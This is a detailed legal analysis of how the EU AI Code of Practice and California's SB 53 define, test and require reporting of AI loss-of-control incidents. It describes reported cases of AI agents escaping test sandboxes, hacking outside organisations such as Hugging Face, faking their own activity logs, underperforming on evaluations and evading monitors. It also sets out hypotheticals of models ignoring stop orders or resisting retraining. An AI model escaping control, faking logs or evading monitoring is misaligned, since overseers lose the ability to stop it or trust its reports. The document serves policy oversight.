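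Companies revise these substitutes as they learn more. Anthropic's early policy treated autonomous replication as a threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered required those safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research. These changes may reflect the danger more accurately, but the Code lists self-replication as one of eight origins of loss of control.

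### What the substitutes miss

The legal category is wider than any of these tests. Suppose a model runs the cranes at a port and keeps moving containers after its operators order it to stop. It cannot do AI research, so it would not cross OpenAI's self-improvement threshold or Anthropic's research threshold, and it isn't deceiving anyone, so it would pass xAI's honesty test. But people can no longer reliably shut it down, which the Code's definition covers. If the cranes could foreseeably kill more than 50 people in one incident, the model could also present a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

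The substitutes can also be met when people are still in control. If a company used AI for all its research, its models would cross Anthropic's research threshold even if staff could still inspect the work, retrain the models and stop them at any time. This false alarm is less worrying than the port case, because the company would add safeguards it might need later.

The ability to modify a model gets especially little attention. None of the thresholds in the table directly measures whether a model keeps its old goals when engineers retrain it. METR's sabotage tier includes the related behaviour of passing hidden objectives to successors, but a model could resist its own retraining without altering any other model. Developers could test for this resistance by trying to change a model's goals and then checking its behaviour in situations that were not in its training.

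Control can also fail because of how a company works, even if no model is especially deceptive. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither law has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight, and that most existing frameworks focus on misalignment within the model. Its proposed test for internal use is whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes. By this test, engineers have lost control if they approve thousands of AI-written changes a day without understanding them and later find that they cannot undo them, even if every model did what it was told. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to covering this case because it considers how heavily people rely on a system, but it still requires a plausible route to sabotage and global catastrophe.

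A developer could reply that its capability thresholds are deliberately cautious, because a model too weak to deceive its overseers or automate research is unlikely to cause a global disaster by escaping. That is a good reason to concentrate tests on the most capable models, but it does not apply to the cranes, which could kill people without any deception. A signatory also still has to assess the risks covered by the rest of the Code's definition.

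## Who decides whether the risk is present, and who can overrule the developer?

Under both texts, the developer sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and makes the first judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. In the EU, the Commission can reject that judgement, test the model itself and require changes. In California, the Attorney General can ask a court to penalise a developer that breaks its own rules or misleads the public, but SB 53 doesn't let any official replace the developer's threshold with a stricter one.

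### How much the developer decides

Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous once it can "reliably" evade monitoring, and a model does so in 45 of 100 tests. The company decides whether 45% is reliable, whether the tests were realistic, and whether the model would have done better with other tools. Each of these judgments, even if made honestly, could determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

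Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI runs tests before deployment as proxies for dangerous abilities. Some of these tests can help show that a model has not reached a new threshold, but they cannot prove that it has. Staff therefore weigh the scores against other evidence, such as experts' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the process for EU purposes. OpenAI "may" also consult outside experts of its choosing.

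It makes sense for the developer to assess the risk first, because its staff know how they trained the model and can test it months before anyone else. But they also have a reason to prefer a finding of low risk, since a model that crosses a threshold may need expensive safeguards or a later release date. How much the developer's judgement matters therefore depends on who can challenge it and on what grounds.

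### Evaluators and the scientific panel in the EU

The independent evaluators that the Code requires are usually the first outsiders who can disagree with the developer, but they have no veto. If an evaluator concludes that a model can hide its actions from monitors and the signatory disagrees, the signatory still decides whether the risk is acceptable. However, the signatory must include available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report, so the AI Office can see the disagreement and ask about it.

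The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts independent of AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give reasons for the alert. It cannot order a company to do anything, but an alert can lead the Commission to use its own powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work.

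Others have weaker ways to challenge a provider. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can lodge a formal complaint about its provider under Article 89. Campaign groups have no such right, but they can still write to the AI Office. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

### How far the Commission can go

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has been able to use the powers below since 2 August 2026.

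| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The Commission can demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance | The request must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The AI Office can test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it, with access that may extend to source code | The information received was insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
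| Request measures (Article 93) | The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a systemic risk requires "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | The Commission can impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

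The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. A provider can be fined for breaching its main duties, refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. It has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers let the Commission disagree with a provider's assessment of the risk. A provider does not satisfy Article 55 just by following a document it wrote. If a signatory sets its loss-of-control tier so high that no model could reach it, the Commission can find the assessment inadequate even if the signatory applied the tier as written. Following the Code still helps the provider, because the Commission must take commitments made under it into account when setting a fine.

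Under the AI Act, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding information, access or changes. If the provider offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This could produce safeguards faster than a contested case would, but outsiders might learn little about how serious the risk was.

The Commission's powers are least certain for models still in development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until the provider places the model on the market. A company that signs the Code accepts its rules on development and internal use, but could argue that the Commission cannot enforce them against a model the company never releases. The Commission could reply that it may examine how a company manages risk across its models once one of them is on the market. The argument matters for loss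 of control because OpenAI's models escaped during testing in July 2026.

The Commission's only known use of these powers so far is the round of information requests it sent in August 2026. The Commission will learn from the replies how companies justify their conclusions, which it would need to know before testing a model or requiring changes.

### What SB 53 lets California enforce

Under section 22757.15 of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

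SB 53's penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers. They must still meet the law's basic duties and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. California could instead try to enforce these duties through its general law against unlawful business practices.

The ban on false statements comes closest to letting California challenge a developer's judgement about risk. If a developer announced that its model posed no material risk of evading control, but its own tests suggested otherwise, the Attorney General could argue in court that the announcement was misleading and use the test results as evidence.

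The good-faith defence also applies here, but it protects an honest statement only if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer saw no escape attempts in 20 test runs and declared the risk negligible, a court might find even an honest statement unreasonable, because 20 runs without an attempt cannot rule out that the model would try to escape in one run out of ten.

The defence covers only statements. A company that breaks its framework by accident can't rely on the defence, although the court could treat the mistake as less severe when setting the penalty.

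SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a more limited role. OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass them to other authorities, but it cannot impose a penalty or order a developer to change an assessment. If OES thought a developer's confidential internal-use summary understated the risk, it could ask the developer about it or alert the Attorney General, but it would have no right under the statute to test the model.

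### Employees who disagree

An employee may know that a test was weak long before any official does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A warning can be protected even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

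SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees' reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, campaign groups, or OES. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety is not a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This heavy burden should make companies wary of punishing safety staff, but it does not oblige them to accept that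 the staff are right.

### A yearly review of who is regulated

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is regulated. It does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to consider whether "evading the control" is clear enough or whether 50 casualties is the right threshold. The Legislature can change that definition at any time, but no review of it is scheduled.

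The department must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a definition applies. Revenue and training compute are much easier to verify than a model's ability to evade control. SB 53 has no similar requirement for the thresholds in a developer's framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a promise

The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating required OpenAI to put safeguards against misalignment in place before launch, to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging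 safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have done so.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

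If the framework already contained the autonomy condition, OpenAI only had to show that the model did not meet it. If the safety report added the condition, OpenAI had changed its rule, and a material change requires a modified framework and a published justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not specify who decides what an unclear framework means. In practice, a judge would decide, but only if the Attorney General sued. Courts often interpret unclear contracts against whoever drafted them. A safety framework isn't a contract, but applying the same principle would stop companies from benefiting from their own vague wording.

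Even on OpenAI's reading, the company alone had judged whether the model was autonomous. It told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This objection casts doubt on the company's conclusion but does not disprove it, because a benchmark score does not show how much autonomy is dangerous.

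The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. But violations are harder to catch when a company's promises are vague.

### The missing tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The new complaint concerned the risk tiers in the company's Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tier for any of the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework,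 which has no category for loss of control. Astra therefore received a cyber rating of "Critical" but no rating for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That description does not explain the missing tiers, because the document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

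Four passages in OpenAI's framework matter most for the dispute:

- The company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.
- It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- When deciding whether to accept a remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
- It documents the results in a report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches.

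None of these passages expressly commits OpenAI to publishing a tier. OpenAI could have assigned Astra a tier internally and published other details of the assessment. It could also argue that tiers were not yet "practicable" for loss of control, since it describes most of those tiers as exploratory. So the charge that OpenAI broke a promise to publish ratings is weaker than it first seems.

The charge against OpenAI is stronger if it rests on SB 53's requirement that large developers summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in transparency reports. If OpenAI assessed Astra for catastrophic loss-of-control risk, it had to publish a summary. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from the framework. Its best answer would be that its published alignment tests were the assessment, although it called them something else.

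The tests give that answer some support. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring, and that it sometimes evades OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

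These results are directly relevant to OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier, which a model reaches only if it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. A model that "can sometimes" evade monitors might fall just short of that tier or reach it with better prompting. The overview provides evidence about the risk but does not place Astra in a tier.

The AI Office may know more than the public, because the Code entitles it to OpenAI's Model Report.

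SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the size of any penalty would depend on how a court counted them. Three releases could mean three violations and a maximum of $3 million. If each missing category counted separately, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million.

### California goes to court on other grounds

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its older unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The title page of the Attorney General's complaint does not cite SB 53. Unfair-competition law covers unlawful practices, so the state might be able to use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair-competition claim.

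The older laws let the state challenge OpenAI's conduct as well as its promises. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. SB 53 provides for neither remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI had asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The request suggests that OpenAI did not think the law already required this.

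The fines would matter less than a court order. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state could seek more by counting misleading statements as separate violations.

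The figure of 80 also shows why the power to demand answers is useful. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that it is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is still the state's account of what the company reported, and an admission of lost control in this sense does not establish that each case met the Code's definition or SB 53's evasion clause.

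Demanding answers from a developer also has limits. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

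### Trusting companies and verifying their claims

In a November 2026 study of the "trust but verify" approach for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave open how detailed developers' frameworks should be, which would affect disputes like the two over OpenAI. For example, it would be easy to check whether a developer had followed a framework that said "we will publish a loss-of-control tier with every release."

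SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Officials receive documents, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, which could help a later investigation. But the law does not require an independent test, and a developer can accurately summarize a bad one. For example, a report that a model did not escape would be true but almost useless if testers never gave the model the tools it would need to escape.

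The EU has better tools for verification than California, since the AI Office can demand access to a model and run its own tests. The Office still needs people who can design tests that a capable model won't recognise as tests, and it must choose which models to examine. California could partly catch up if legislators adopt the independent testing that Governor Newsom proposed in November.

Verification could also become harder as companies hand more research to their models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that California must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. At that point, a company's evidence that a model is under control might come largely from tests designed and graded by the same model or a closely related one. An outside evaluator would then have to check the tests and their grading as well as the model.

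Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them move between companies, research groups and government. One contributor to the Carnegie study now works at OES, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the study works at OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise to the agency that receives companies' reports, but they also mean a regulator may have to rely on evaluators who recently worked for the developer they are checking or hope to work there next.

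## When must a loss-of-control incident be reported?

Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to report every loss of control. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control that causes no injury or catastrophic harm only if the model deceived them in a way that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk. The Code covers more kinds of harm and sets shorter deadlines for some of them, but it may not cover an escape that does no serious damage.

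### SB 53's four kinds of incident

Section 22757.11(d), in AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
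4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and not if it happens in a test meant to provoke such deception.

The loss-of-control category has a much lower threshold than the definition of catastrophic risk, because one injury is enough. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignores a stop command and the robot breaks a worker's arm, the developer must report it. Property damage alone does not count, so an escaped model that destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone falls outside this category. That damage is also below the billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic harm.

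The Legislature wrote "loss of control" in this incident category instead of "evading the control", which suggests a different meaning. The category may therefore cover a model that can't be shut down because its off switch is broken. If such a model injures someone, the developer would be unwise to leave the incident unreported on the grounds that the model didn't evade anyone's control.

The word "causing" could limit the category further. Suppose an agent locks a hospital's records, its operators cannot stop it, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The developer might blame the hospital for having no backups. The definition of catastrophic risk only requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, so a court could decide that "causing" requires a closer link.

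Only reports in the deception category can warn the state before anyone gets hurt, because every other category requires harm. This category applies only if the model deceives its developer, so lying to a user or tricking another company is not enough. Evaluations designed to elicit deception are exempt, which makes sense because developers would have less reason to test for deception if they had to report every model that deceived them when told to. Other tests are not exempt, so the exception would not apply if a model secretly disabled its monitor during a maths test.

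The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to apply, because SB 53 does not specify what the risk must have increased from. One reading is that the model must be more dangerous than earlier models. Another is that the incident must reveal more risk than the developer knew about before. If a model fakes a log for the first time, its abilities may be no greater than the day before, but the developer has learned that it can't rely on the logs. The second reading fits the word "demonstrates" better and would give the state more warnings.

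### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. OES's form must cover the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

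The 24-hour rule can miss imminent harm because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm that has already happened. For example, engineers might discover that an escaped model is about to interfere with a hospital's ventilators. If nobody has been hurt yet and the model has not deceived its developer, SB 53 does not require them to warn anyone. Most engineers would warn the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it, but an emergency rule should cover this case.

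SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not penalise a developer for failing to look. A company that checks its logs every day will therefore have to report sooner than one that checks them once a year. The Code has a similar weakness, because its deadlines run from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, but it also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, media coverage and research papers.

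From January 2027, OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers conclude that their incidents don't qualify, that report could be nearly empty even after a year of serious failures.

### The Code's four deadlines

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline for an initial report to the AI Office depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly. The last column of the table leaves out SB 53's deception category, which applies even if no harm occurs.

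| Result | Deadline under the Code | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if someone is hurt or the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of a model's weights, whether by thieves or by the model itself | 5 days | Only if someone is hurt or the harm is catastrophic |
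| Death | 10 days | Yes, if loss of control or tampering with the weights caused it, or if it was part of a catastrophe |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Bodily injury on the same conditions as death; other harm only on a catastrophic scale |

A signatory must report the harm if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused it, even without proof. It does not need to decide whether anyone lost control of the model, so it must also report a death that the model causes while doing exactly what a criminal told it to.

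*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the deadlines in both texts as tiered by severity. The Code's deadlines also seem to reflect urgency, since signatories have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. An attack may still be spreading, and other companies may need to defend themselves.

The initial report must describe the chain of events, the harm and what the signatory is doing about it. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed. SB 53 requires a short statement, which would give OES much less information.

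The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must report near misses only when a serious incident has occurred and the signatory has noticed a connected pattern while monitoring a released model. For example, if a model takes down a power station after 40 failed attempts on other stations, the signatory must report what it knows about those attempts, though it may leave them out of the initial report. If all 41 attempts fail, the rules on serious incidents require no report.

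### Is a cybersecurity breach a "serious incident"?

The Code's five-day deadline looks like the obvious rule for an escaped model, but it may not apply to every escape. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definition prevails wherever the Code uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, and "serious incident" is one of those terms. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

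- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list of four outcomes includes neither cybersecurity breaches nor loss of control. Suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server and engineers delete the copy an hour later. The Code includes self-exfiltration in the class of incidents with a five-day reporting deadline, but this event led to none of the four outcomes.

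A signatory could argue that Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines and does not add to the definition. On this reading, a breach would be reportable only if it also leads to a listed outcome. The five-day class would still serve a purpose by shortening the deadline from 15 days to five for a cyberattack that seriously damages property.

The AI Office could reply that the Code lists breaches separately from property damage, and that self-exfiltration would rarely cause immediate harm of the kind the Act lists. Signatories agreed to this wording, and a voluntary code can go further than the Act. But the glossary states which definition applies if the two conflict, so the signatory has the stronger textual argument.

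In practice, the vague terms in Article 3(49) may narrow the gap. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of them undefined or loosely defined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. Stolen data might count as harm to property, and a breach that exposes personal data might infringe rules that protect fundamental rights. A signatory in doubt also risks little by reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

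### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack in California?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were the attackers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack.

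Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was limited. This rules out every category except deception, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the elements of that category in July and found each of them uncertain. Later evidence has made some of them clearer:

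1. **Did the models use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** In July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the answer is probably yes.
2. **Did they do so to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring?** Breaking out of a closed environment subverts a control, but it isn't necessarily deceptive. The faked logs are better evidence, because staff use logs to monitor what agents do.
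3. **Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it?** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reads the exception too broadly. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply.
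4. **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. On the other hand, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of SB 53's three routes to catastrophe, and the incident showed that OpenAI's models could carry one out against a real company without anyone at OpenAI noticing in time.

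The state decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He testified about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. But OES didn't interpret the law more broadly afterwards. A September article in Mission Local quoted a spokesperson as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

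That describes the law fairly, but it doesn't settle this case, in which the company's own models carried out the attack. The evidence on catastrophic risk is open to argument, so OES's conclusion is defensible, though a court could reasonably reach a different one.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 requires a report only once the developer has established deception and increased risk, even though officials may need a report to find out whether either was present. They add that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same way and so have the same problem. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

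Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but in September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible, because SB 1047 defined a safety incident without requiring deception. However, the definition required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, as it could under SB 53. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

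Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain its part. If a model escaped and nobody outside the company noticed, the state might never learn of it.

OpenAI also controlled much of what the outside investigators could examine. They looked at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A mandatory report in California would not have filled these gaps, because SB 53 requires so little detail.

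### Did OpenAI have to report it in the EU?

OpenAI has signed the Code, so the remaining questions are whether the rules apply to a model that is being tested and whether the attack was a serious incident.

The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes testing. But the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the July attacks. The answer could differ between the two models OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The exclusion would be hard to invoke for any model already on the EU market and much easier for the unreleased one. Since both models were involved in the attack, OpenAI could not easily have reported on only one.

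Whether the attack was a serious incident depends on its consequences, as Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* pointed out in July. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and was still checking whether the breach affected customer or partner data. The fundamental-rights part of Article 3(49) might apply if the attackers reached personal data. If they reached only technical files, the AI Office would have to argue that the breach seriously harmed Hugging Face's property.

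Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. An equally alarming escape could cause no serious harm, for example if the target's defences held.

If the attack was reportable under the EU Code, OpenAI had five days to file an initial report after learning that its models were involved. It knew by 21 July at the latest, so that report would have been due by 26 July. If SB 53 had required a report to California, it would have been due by 5 August.

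OpenAI seems to have told the Commission in time. The Indian Express reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them of their incidents before these became public. Mondaq reports that OpenAI learned of its models' role only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. If so, OpenAI briefed the Commission within the five days. But the officials described bilateral contacts, which may not have included everything an initial report must contain.

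In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. These requests do not settle whether the companies had a duty to report, because the AI Office can ask for information without establishing that a serious incident took place.

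OpenAI did file an incident report about a different case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

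Edits to a little-used wiki seem unlikely to have caused serious harm under Article 3(49). OpenAI may have read the Code's five-day class broadly, or it may have preferred to report a doubtful case. Either way, companies may report more than the Act's definition requires. The spokesperson would not disclose when the report arrived, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that the timing is what matters. A report filed only after journalists had linked the agents to OpenAI would have given the AI Office no early warning.

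### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs.

Under SB 53, the breaches would be reportable only if they injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved qualifying deception. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that none of the summer's escapes, including Anthropic's and a similar one at Meta, triggered the law. Anthropic's case would involve qualifying deception only if the models misled Anthropic itself. A model that breaks out of its test and openly attacks the wrong target, with its actions visible in the logs, has not deceived its developer.

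In the EU, Anthropic would face the same questions as OpenAI about testing and serious harm, but it would have to assess serious harm separately for each victim. For example, one breach might have exposed personal data while the other two did no lasting damage. If more than one breach was reportable and they occurred close enough together, the Code would let Anthropic cover them in a single report.

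### Proposals to widen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. In a post that Engadget quotes at length, OpenAI proposes that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

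The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means it would also cover some failed attempts. But it would miss other kinds of loss of control, such as a model copying itself within OpenAI's own network or shutting down a water company's pumps without reading any confidential files. It would probably also miss the German wiki case, unless the agents reached something confidential.

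The quoted proposal is also about monitoring and does not mention a duty to report the findings to the state. If the Legislature adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer might have to monitor for an attack like the one on Hugging Face without having to report it.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, objects that new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies. He argues that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

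The cost objection is reasonable, since OpenAI reports that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But few start-ups can afford to train a model large enough for SB 53 to cover. The Legislature could also limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as it did with safety frameworks.

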